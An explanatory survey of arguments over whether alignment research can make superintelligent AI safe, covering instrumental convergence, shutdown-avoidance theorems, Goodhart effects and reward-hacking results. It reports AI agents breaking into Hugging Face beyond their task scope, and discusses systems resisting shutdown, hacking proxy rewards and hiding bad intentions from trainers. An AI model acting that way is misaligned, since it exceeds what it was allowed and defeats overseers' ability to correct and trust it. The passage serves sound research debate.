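# Whether alignment research alone can make advanced goal-directed AI safe

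## The question and the three claims behind it

An AI system is aligned if it pursues what its designers or users intend. Alignment research is the technical work of making systems aligned and checking that they are. A computer assistant asked to free up disk space is aligned if it deletes temporary files, but not if it deletes the family photographs because they take up the most room. In a more serious case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, classed the attack as a misalignment incident. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, quotes output in which one agent noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same, and concluded that it should continue.

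Almost everyone who works on AI safety thinks alignment research is worth doing, but they disagree about how much it can achieve. If it went as well as anyone could hope, would it be safe to build AI systems far more capable than people, or would some danger remain that no further alignment research could remove?

### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI system much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Stockfish, the leading chess program, outplays any human at chess but can do nothing else. A superintelligence would outperform chemists, generals and diplomats in their own fields roughly as much as Stockfish outperforms grandmasters at chess. Definitions vary a little. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as having superhuman performance in most domains and the ability to act in the physical world. *The Problem*, a 2025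 introduction from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic and military ones.

A goal-directed system chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to produce. The chess engine Stockfish, an example MIRI also uses, defends its pieces and sets traps because those moves lead to a win. If the opponent blocks one plan, it switches to another way of winning. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs is not goal-directed, because its choice of label does not depend on what happens afterwards. Calling a system goal-directed does not imply that it has feelings or desires.

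A system is coherent if its choices are all consistent with one stable ranking of outcomes. A diner who picks soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup is incoherent, because no ranking of the three dishes fits all three choices. Stockfish is close to perfectly coherent within chess.

Residual risk is the chance of catastrophe that would remain however much alignment research people did. AI could pose residual risk because there might be a limit to how well it can be aligned, or because the harm might have a cause that alignment doesn't address. Similarly, better car brakes prevent crashes caused by brake failure, but some of those crashes would remain if every possible brake had a minimum failure rate, and better brakes don't stop a driver who means to hit someone.

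### From Wiener to the call for a halt

The worry is older than most of the field. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) urged people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the purpose they really desire. One of his examples was a machine that plays war games. If the rules for victory do not match what a country wants, the machine may win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival. He also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and nearly drowns. The forum post *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* reproduces both passages and remarks on how closely they match much later discussions of AI risk.

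Wiener was concerned with getting the purpose wrong. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that even a harmless-looking purpose does not make a system safe, because sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He was asking for careful design, which only makes sense if careful design can counteract them.

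The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a wide readership, named another part of the argument the orthogonality thesis. It holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a system could be a superb engineer and use all its skill to make paperclips. If the thesis is true, we can't infer that a system intelligent enough to run the world would run it kindly. But the thesis is only about what is possible, not about which goals a real system is likely to have or how hard it is to install a chosen one. It also counts against the most pessimistic view of alignment, because it implies that a highly intelligent system could have a goal that serves people.

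MIRI itself came to put policy ahead of alignment research. According to its 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", the theory of how an ideal reasoner with goals should work, and from 2017 on a more engineering-heavy programme. In December 2020 Nate Soares, a senior MIRI researcher, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed". By 2023, some of the staff had also been surprised by how impressive GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were, and by how seriously politicians and the public took talk of extinction. MIRI then prioritised policy and communication over research,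 with the aim of an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. One colleague dissented in the same update, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) states the objective most bluntly, as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis has conditions that the title omits. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for Lawfare, quotes it in full. They write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and based on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They do not consider a safe superintelligence impossible, although the title alone suggests that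 they do, and this difference matters for nearly everything that follows from their argument.

### Three claims that people run together

Pessimism about alignment comes in at least three forms.

- The impossibility claim: no method could align a superintelligence, whatever time and talent went into the search.
- The timing claim: workable methods exist, but under present conditions people will not find them before someone builds a superintelligence.
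- The insufficiency claim: people could align such systems and still not be safe.

Yudkowsky holds the timing claim and explicitly rejects the impossibility claim. In MIRI's edition of his 2022 list of "lethalities", he writes that none of it is about anything "being impossible in principle". He thinks that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects the textbook's ideas to be simple, like the ReLU, an activation function used in neural networks. The ReLU returns either its input or zero, whichever is larger, and works much better than the sigmoid, the complicated and fragile function that most builders used for decades before it. On his account, people lack the century of work behind the textbook and the freedom to fail and try again that science normally enjoys.

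His standard of success is so low that he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. MIRI as an organization takes the same position. It expects that safe designs exist in principle but calls them a long-term hope, and it reports that its research leadership puts the chance of extinction without an aggressive policy response above 90 percent. In its 2024 update, MIRI also wrote that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence, which suggests that it thinks a safe one is possible.

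The impossibility claim has fewer defenders. The best developed case is *The Control Problem*, an essay by Remmelt Ellen, who credits the technical reasoning to the philosopher Forrest Landry. Its main argument, called substrate-needs convergence, is that machinery that maintains itself comes over time to favour the physical conditions it needs, and that humans cannot live in those conditions. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, calls long-term alignment from outside "strictly impossible". Ellen compares the search for a safe design to the search for a perpetual motion machine. He also cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who wrote in 2021 that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable. That is a fair complaint about the field, but it does not show that the problem is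 unsolvable, and Ellen grants that it might be solvable but very hard. In the discussion under *The Control Problem*, one commenter objected that the considerations support practical unsolvability at best. Ellen answered that practical unsolvability would be reason enough to restrict AI development. That is true, but it does not support the claim that alignment is impossible.

A narrower version is about present-day language models. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) cites a 2025 paper by M. Arvan that, according to its title, offers a proof that controlling misaligned models "is the best anyone can hope for".

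Nielsen and Großmann defend the insufficiency claim. Nielsen objects to treating "solve the alignment problem" and "make ASI safe for humanity" as the same task, because he thinks the danger lies in the power such systems confer, no matter who directs it. Großmann argues that individually aligned systems can do harm together through their interactions with one another and with human institutions. He also defends a limited form of the impossibility claim, that nobody can guarantee in general that a complex system will stay within its specification in open-ended use, although developers can meet narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

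Some of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of success. For Yudkowsky, it is enough that some people survive. *The Control Problem* requires a guaranteed upper limit on the chance that the machines cause human extinction over the long term, by any route, including side effects that no system planned. One can consistently think that people could someday meet Yudkowsky's standard but never Ellen's.

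The camps also overlap in that MIRI's 2024 update and Yudkowsky's list both accept that one well-behaved system would not be enough to make the world safe. Großmann faults MIRI for a 2026 statement in favour of stopping AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved", because it treats alignment as something to finish once, after which development can resume. The criticism fits that wording, but it fits the 2024 update less well, because the halt proposed there has a second condition, that people can keep the systems out of the hands of "malicious or incautious actors". Yudkowsky's list goes further and counts alignment as a success only if the aligned system does something large enough to prevent other people from building an unaligned one.

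A residual risk, meaning one that would remain after any amount of research, exists only if the impossibility claim or the insufficiency claim is true. If only the timing claim is true, enough research over enough decades would remove the danger, and the remedy is to wait. The claims also depend on different evidence. The timing claim is a forecast about two rates of progress, so a run of good results in alignment research would weaken it. The same results would not weaken the insufficiency claim, because its defenders argue that the risk would remain even if alignment research succeeded.

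### Alignment as ordinary engineering

An opposing view rejects all three claims and holds that alignment is an engineering problem, hard in the way that earlier ones were, which will yield to repeated testing and repair. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on Astral Codex Ten, says most people in AI safety, himself included, are less sure than that. He describes them as uncertain and confused, and says they put the chance that AI turns against humanity in some catastrophic way at "5 or 15 or 30 percent". They look for the least bad incremental steps, such as keeping companies honest, learning more about how AI systems come to have goals, and preparing to respond when the threat is clearer. By his account, MIRI considers such steps far too weak for the danger.

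Kraus defends iteration on the grounds that AI developers can pause the process, look at intermediate results, devise tests and change course. Natural selection, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as a comparison, had no engineer to do this. It favoured reproduction yet produced humans who crave ice cream and junk food. Developers can also use each generation of systems to help make the next one safer, and Kraus finds it hard to rule out that near-future systems will be capable enough to contribute useful ideas while being aligned enough not to kill anyone. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that methods tested on weak systems may fail on the first system strong enough to be lethal. Kraus replies that this would defeat iteration only if there were a sharp break between the two kinds of system, and he thinks they never make clear why they expect one.

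He was writing in December 2025, before the attack on Hugging Face, which complicates both sides' arguments. Years of iteration had not produced agents that reliably stay within the scope of a task. But people discovered the failure, survived it and could study it afterwards, and iteration depends on failures of that kind.

Defenders of the engineering view add that safety has never meant zero risk. Nobody demands a proof that an aircraft cannot crash. This is a good answer to demands for a general guarantee, and Großmann concedes that many applications do not need perfect behaviour. He replies that rare failures add up. A system that fails once in ten million uses and runs a hundred million times a day will fail about ten times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on what one failure can do. Ten wrong invoices are a nuisance, but a single failure that copies itself onto other machines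 might cause many more. The appeal to tolerable risk does not answer Yudkowsky, who asks for far less safety than any aviation regulator would and still expects people not to achieve it.

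## Why skilled pursuit of goals is thought to bring risk by itself

Learning to align a superintelligence in time matters mainly if a misaligned one would usually be dangerous. Several writers argue that it would be, because skill at reaching goals is dangerous whatever the goals are, even without malice. *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes* (Barnett and Gillen, 2024) starts from the work that people will want AI to do.

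### From hard tasks to a motive for power

Barnett and Gillen have in mind projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. Nobody can write out the steps for curing cancer in advance, as a recipe does for a cake. People can only describe the result they want, such as a treatment that removes all the cancer cells and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed. The system has to find the steps itself, from a vast number of possible sequences of actions of which very few succeed, and get round obstacles that nobody foresaw. They conclude that a system able to do this will be approximately "consequentialist", their word for goal-directed. They think a system that does easier work, such as writing fairly simple code, can be both useful and safe, but it could not run a research programme.

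A search over outcomes selects whatever scores well, so it rejects a method people would hate only if their objection lowers the score. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. This did no harm, but a more capable system has more methods to choose from, and some of them would be harmful.

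Bostrom claimed that a few intermediate goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources, raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He called this instrumental convergence. For example, a machine that is switched off can neither cure cancer nor make paperclips, and money, energy and computers help with both. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) recounts an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing hardware. The machine could do this without any hostility toward people, because they are made of useful material and might switch it off.

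Barnett and Gillen add that developers train present systems by rewarding what they do, and that many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. They argue that developers therefore cannot tell which goal they have installed, and that by default it will not be the intended one. They consider an aligned or safely constrained powerful system possible but unlikely with current methods, so their argument supports only the timing claim.

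Thorstad thinks the usual argument conflates three claims of very different strength: that power is useful to an agent, that the agent will pursue it, and that the agent will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. He writes that money would help with many of his own goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state can seek power without obliterating its rivals, since it may care at least modestly about the people who live in them.

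How well a modest concern for human control protects people depends on how strongly the agent values its other goals. Thorstad grants that an agent could value another goal enough to give up human control for it, but he asks for evidence that developers will build such agents. The fact that power is useful is not evidence of this, because it doesn't show how much an agent will value one goal relative to another.

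### What coherence requires

Another argument is that capable systems will tend to become coherent. Suppose the diner with circular preferences, who prefers soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup, will pay a dollar for any swap he likes. He starts with pasta and pays a dollar to swap it for salad, another to swap the salad for soup, and a third to swap the soup for pasta. He now has what he started with but is three dollars poorer, and the cycle can repeat. Philosophers call this a money pump.

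Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a more general result in the 1940s. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, has no preference cycles, and meets two further technical conditions. Then it chooses as if it gave every outcome a number and picked the gamble with the highest average, weighting each number by the outcome's probability. Proponents of the coherence argument infer that training, or a system's own efforts to stop wasting resources, will push capable systems towards maximising something.

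A coherent agent could be maximising almost anything. A diner who always ranks soup above salad and salad above pasta is coherent and endangers nobody, and a machine that wants above all to be shut down can be just as coherent. If the ranking may cover whole histories of behaviour, then every possible behaviour is coherent, because even a machine that twitches forever can count as maximising the number of twitches. To conclude that a system is dangerous, one has to assume that its goals concern the state of the world and that it pursues them on a large scale, and the coherence theorems don't establish either assumption. Barnett and Gillen try to establish them with their argument from hard tasks.

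Coherence at each moment also does not guarantee that a system will keep the same goals over time. Bostrom thought that a system would try to keep its goals, since an agent that stops wanting paperclips will make fewer of them. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, co-written by Helena Ward and Jen Semler, denies that rationality requires this, because an agent that gives up a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to take the means to any goal it has. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, comes closer to Bostrom, concluding that instrumental rationality does favour keeping one's desires. Neither result shows how strong the tendency would be in a trained system.

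### A theorem about shutdown

Turner and colleagues tried to prove the intuition about power. A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose a machine can either shut itself down permanently or enter a room that leads to three other end states, A, B and C, any of which it can stay in for ever. Each of the four end states has a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the machine maximises its average reward over the long run.

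Each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are in the room. The machine therefore does best by avoiding shutdown in three cases out of four, although nobody gave it the goal of surviving. With k end states in the room, the chance is k/(k + 1), which is 99.9 percent when k is 999.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues do not require rewards to be drawn at random. They take any set of rewards and consider every way of assigning those rewards to states. If the rewards in the small case are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them. Six put the 4 on shutdown, and the other 18 put it in the room. For environments with the right symmetries, Turner and colleagues proved that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the arrangements of any reward function. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a sequel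 by Turner and Tadepalli, raised the figure to at least three quarters for a map with four such end states. It adds that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal for the character in the video game Pac-Man.

They also define power, as the average, over many possible goals, of how well an agent could do from where it stands:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

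Here V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how heavily the agent weights later rewards. The fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

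The proofs assume a perfectly optimal agent in a world with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. The 3-in-4 figure also assumes that the agent looks far ahead. If it cared only about its next step, it would compare shutdown with the doorway of the room, and the odds would be even. Most importantly, the count gives every arrangement of rewards the same weight. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, although they suspect that one without bad incentives to seek power may be hard to find. They only conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at other agents' expense, and they write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others.

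Thorstad challenges the counting argument with a case he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a sealed dormitory of 300 states. In each, the machine does something harmless in its head, such as counting sheep. The best of the 303 end states is now in the dormitory 99 percent of the time, so by the same reasoning most machines would choose to go there. A sensible machine would presumably treat 300 ways of counting sheep as nearly equivalent. But if we may merge states because the machine cares little about the difference, the fact that shutdown is only one state no longer shows that the machine will resist it.

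I think this means we can't use the count as evidence of how common shutdown-avoiding systems will be. But a machine that has been switched off still can't do anything more for a goal in the outside world, which is the kind of goal people will pay for.

Gallow's results are also weaker than Bostrom's conclusion that instrumental convergence leads to catastrophe. Gallow gives agents randomly selected desires and finds that they tend to keep those desires and to prefer choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds that agents tend to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering people might close options by leaving fewer agents to deal with.

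Developers select trained systems for behaving well rather than drawing them at random. Thorstad also thinks that language models understand far more of what people mean than the tomato-watering agent did. He asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence of understanding but much weaker evidence of how a system will act, since one agent in the Hugging Face attack carried on even though it recognised that it was out of bounds.

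### Imitation or outcomes

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes (2026) asks how a capable AI finds the right actions. An AI that founds companies and runs them for years, or invents a new science, is not choosing at random. He knows of only two explanations that work in practice. One is imitation, in which developers train a system to predict what a skilled person would do and then have it do that. The other is choice by outcomes, in which the system searches for actions that lead to results it scores highly. Planning algorithms do this, as does reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and repeats the ones that earn reward.

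He argues that systems that imitate people learn ordinary human restraint along with human skills, while systems that choose actions by their outcomes are "ruthless by default", because a rule such as "it's bad to lie" turns into "it's bad to get caught lying". He thinks language models get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, so their mostly decent behaviour does not reassure him about later systems.

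Byrnes considers two ways AI could reach superintelligence. In the first, language models keep relying mainly on imitation and never get far beyond what people already know, so some other design that chooses actions by their outcomes gets there instead. In the second, someone gets language models to go far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks is possible only by making them choose by outcomes too. Byrnes expects the first, but he concludes that in either case superintelligence will be ruthless unless somebody first invents a way to prevent that.

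To show the limits of imitation, Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box with a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To progress without outside help, as humanity did from the Stone Age to the present, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, he argues, their errors would pile up. They would have to check ideas against results, and after centuries of learning this way, very little of the original imitation would be left.

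Several commenters on the post accept much of this but reject the conclusion. A language model learns to imitate people before it learns from outcomes, so the later training might produce a system that chooses actions by their outcomes but has humanlike goals. One commenter put the chance of "nice AIs" above 50 percent if developers continue character training, which teaches a model chosen traits, while the model keeps learning. The commenter wrote that people interpret new experiences through their existing values, which often strengthens those values.

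Byrnes answered that endless learning needs some standard of success, and that maximising this standard would eventually outweigh the niceness. The commenter suggested giving character training a fixed share of the total, so that it never shrinks to nothing. This suggestion seems to expose a gap in Byrnes's argument. He has a reason to expect that results will dominate what the system learns about the world, but he would need a further argument to show that they must also overwrite what it cares about. But nobody in the exchange has an experiment showing that restraint survives that much further learning.

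Others asked why there are only two explanations. One suggested having a model think for a long time and then training it on the best of what it writes. Another pointed out that people constantly learn from things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor ruthless pursuit of a goal. Byrnes replied that training a model on its own conclusions would also train it on its mistakes, and that repeating this would make it worse. The disagreement is therefore partly about capability. Byrnes allows that if such a method did reach superintelligence, that might be good news compared with what he expects.

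People are the obvious counterexample, since they choose by outcomes well enough to have built a civilisation and are mostly not ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain. He thinks a comparable solution for AI probably exists, and he is working on one. So his claim, too, is about timing rather than whether ruthlessness can be cured. One critic argued that evolution needed no special trick, because people who seemed like good allies did better and faking it was hard, so most people became good allies in fact. Developers can inspect an AI far more closely than people can inspect one another. Byrnes doubts that this pressure would work on a superintelligence, which could notice when honest behaviour benefits it and copy that behaviour only for as long as it does. He adds that training against the bad intentions developers detect would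 teach the system to hide them.

He said he would "definitely" feel confused if a company skipped imitation entirely, trained a model by reinforcement learning from a random starting point, and got a non-ruthless result. He would probably feel confused if a model still behaved well after so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning was no longer in any recognisable language. The second result is more likely, since developers have little reason to give up imitation.

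### Consistent and scattered errors

These arguments all suppose that when a capable system goes wrong, its actions still serve some goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested whether the errors of language models look like that. They generally gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into bias, the part that repeats, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

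error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, which is variance divided by total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose errors have no consistent direction scores 1. They did the research in the summer of 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about a model's attitudes to safety.

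The clearest finding was that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more their errors varied. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were still markedly less consistent, although about as accurate.

The results on model size were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, a trend that Hägele and colleagues call noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they improved faster at identifying the lowest point than at moving towards it steadily.

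The researchers drew 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in proportion to the size of the group, and bias stayed the same. An agent acting in the world often can't average this way, because it can't undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a forum post from February 2026, objects that the study's measure of incoherence is only a ratio. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance scores close to 1 while making hardly any errors, and a rock counts as perfectly coherent. The post also notes that among Google's Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. A co-author of the study replied that the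 word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the measurements but argues that they combine at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes.

A system that makes scattered errors may still be powerful. A commenter under the February post noted that Google was probably better coordinated when it had fewer than ten employees, yet it is far more capable now.

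Hägele and colleagues state the most important limit themselves. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe there was no meaningful gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Where there is such a gap, they worry that the consistent error it causes will dominate as greater capability removes other kinds of error. Byrnes, Barnett and Gillen have this situation in mind.

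## Whether an almost correct goal is safe

Hägele and colleagues used tasks with clear right answers. Much of what people want from a powerful system has no clear right answer, so developers train it on a measurable stand-in, or proxy, such as a score learned from human ratings. Proxies tend to fail in the way Goodhart's law describes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that reject their most qualified applicants to look more selective.

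Whether an almost correct proxy is safe depends on where its errors are. Suppose a proxy scores every possible plan from 0 to 100 and is never off by more than 1 point. Then the plan with the highest score is at most 2 points worse than the best possible plan, however many plans the system searches. A proxy is more dangerous if it is accurate on the plans people have checked but badly wrong about some they haven't, because a stronger system will search more of the unchecked plans.

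### A good that the goal leaves out

Suppose a city divides a budget of 10 between schools (a) and parks (b), and its people value the result at √a + √b, so each extra unit spent on either adds less value than the one before. An even split is best, with a value of √5 + √5, or about 4.47. A system that maximises only √a spends everything on schools, which people value at √10, or about 3.16.

The system helps at first. If the city starts with 1 unit for schools and 9 for parks, the total value is 4, and it rises to 4.47 as the system moves money towards an even split. Every transfer after that makes people worse off, while the system's score keeps rising. Moving the last unit raises the score by 0.16 but lowers the total value by 0.84. A weaker system that could move only half the money would have looked like a success.

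Giving parks too little weight does much less damage than leaving them out. A system that gives parks half their proper weight maximises √a + ½√b, so it spends 8 on schools and 2 on parks. People get 4.24, about 5 percent less than the best possible result.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of the city example. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and want more of each, limited resources force trade-offs between them, and the proxy omits at least one. The first theorem is that if the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could still raise its proxy score by giving up some of that attribute.

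Their second theorem gives two conditions under which true value eventually falls below any given level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states with at least a given value form a compact set). Diminishing returns can help meet this condition. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough. Spending on parks can't go below zero, so the city's loss stops at 3.16. For the habitability of the planet, the lower limit is plausibly low enough to be catastrophic.

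A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent earns a large reward M for reaching its real goal, but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can earn M again. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 for each step spent in an intermediate state on the way to the goal. Although M/20 is small next to M, an agent that maximises average proxy reward stays in the intermediate state for ever, because it can earn M/20 at every step but M only rarely.

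### A goal with noise in it

Now suppose that the score of each plan is its true value plus an independent random error. If both are normally distributed with mean 0, then

expected true value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error)

If the true value and the error in the score have equal variances, a plan that scores 4 has an expected true value of only 2. Choosing plans with higher scores still helps, since a plan that scores 6 has an expected true value of 3.

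The result changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, which means roughly that extreme values are not very rare. If two strangers' heights add up to an extraordinary total, both are probably tall, but if their fortunes add up to a billion dollars, one is probably very rich and the other could be anyone. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are distributed like fortunes and true values like heights, a very high score is almost entirely error. As the required score rises, the expected true value falls back to that of a plan picked at random. "Catastrophic" here means that the optimisation adds no true value, which need not harm anyone.

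The same problem affects a common safeguard. When developers train a language model on a learned reward, they usually penalise it for moving far from its original behaviour, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can behave almost exactly as before but rarely produce an output with an enormous score. Its average score can then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays near zero.

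They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, harder selection can keep raising true value without limit. But the errors probably aren't independent in practice. In one of their examples, only mediocre plans have errors in their scores, so nearly all the highest scores belong to mediocre plans with errors that inflate their scores, and harder selection keeps choosing mediocre plans.

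Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw on work by El-Mhamdi and co-authors to describe three regimes of optimising a proxy. In benign Goodhart, true value has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, and optimisation remains useful. As the error's tail becomes heavier, optimisation first becomes useless (weak Goodhart) and then harmful (strong Goodhart). Maier and colleagues consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves many dimensions of human preferences unconstrained.

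The theorems cover only particular families of distributions. Nobody can measure the tail of the error between a specified goal and the true one, because nobody can write down the true goal. This is not evidence that the strong regime applies, but it means people might discover the breaking point only by passing it, which matters a great deal if a powerful system's actions cannot be undone.

### When a proxy cannot be hacked

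Reward hacking is optimising a proxy in a way that leads to poor results by the true standard. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if they rank at least one pair of policies, or ways of behaving, in opposite orders. In one of their examples, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values all three rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it uncleaned, a higher proxy score never means a worse result for the owner, so the proxy is not hackable.

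The guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.6 and never cleans another room, it scores 0.6 on the proxy. If it cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and always cleans the kitchen, it scores only 0.5, although the owner gets 1.5 clean rooms on average instead of 0.6.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is general. Over all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards values all policies equally. Restricting the system to policies that score nearly as high as possible on the proxy doesn't help, but restricting it to a finite list of policies does, because some useful proxies are then unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small missing condition to the finite-list result and proves a similar impossibility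 for systems that have the right reward but a mistaken model of the world. For these systems, even a finite list gives no general guarantee. A perfect goal would therefore not be enough by itself, because a system can also exploit errors in its own predictions.

A hackable proxy isn't necessarily dangerous. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their definition clearly too restrictive. A proxy that is never more than 1 point off the true score can still be hackable, but optimising it lowers the true score by at most 2 points. The theorem rules out a proxy that differs from the true goal and can never mislead, but it leaves open whether research could produce one that never misleads badly, so it doesn't establish the impossibility claim.

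### What experiments have found

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation of language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement, and they optimised language models against proxies for it. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

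where R is the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. By this formula, the whole gain is gone once d reaches about 2.7 times its value at the peak. Larger language models over-optimised by about as much as smaller ones, and the KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold score reached at a given distance.

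*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not solve the problem. But a rise and fall is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so picking the highest-scoring of many answers causes no systematic decline.

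*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy on 320 test examples fell by 43 percentage points after it was trained against a proxy reward. The model got 141 examples wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only 4 that it had previously gotten wrong. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon.

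The evidence on whether scale makes over-optimisation worse is mixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites work in which more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. It also cites work in which larger reward models gave better results, and in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. In all of these experiments, though, the researchers could detect a decline because they had some independent measure of quality, and people supervising a superintelligence might have nothing comparable.

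### Whose values the goal should contain

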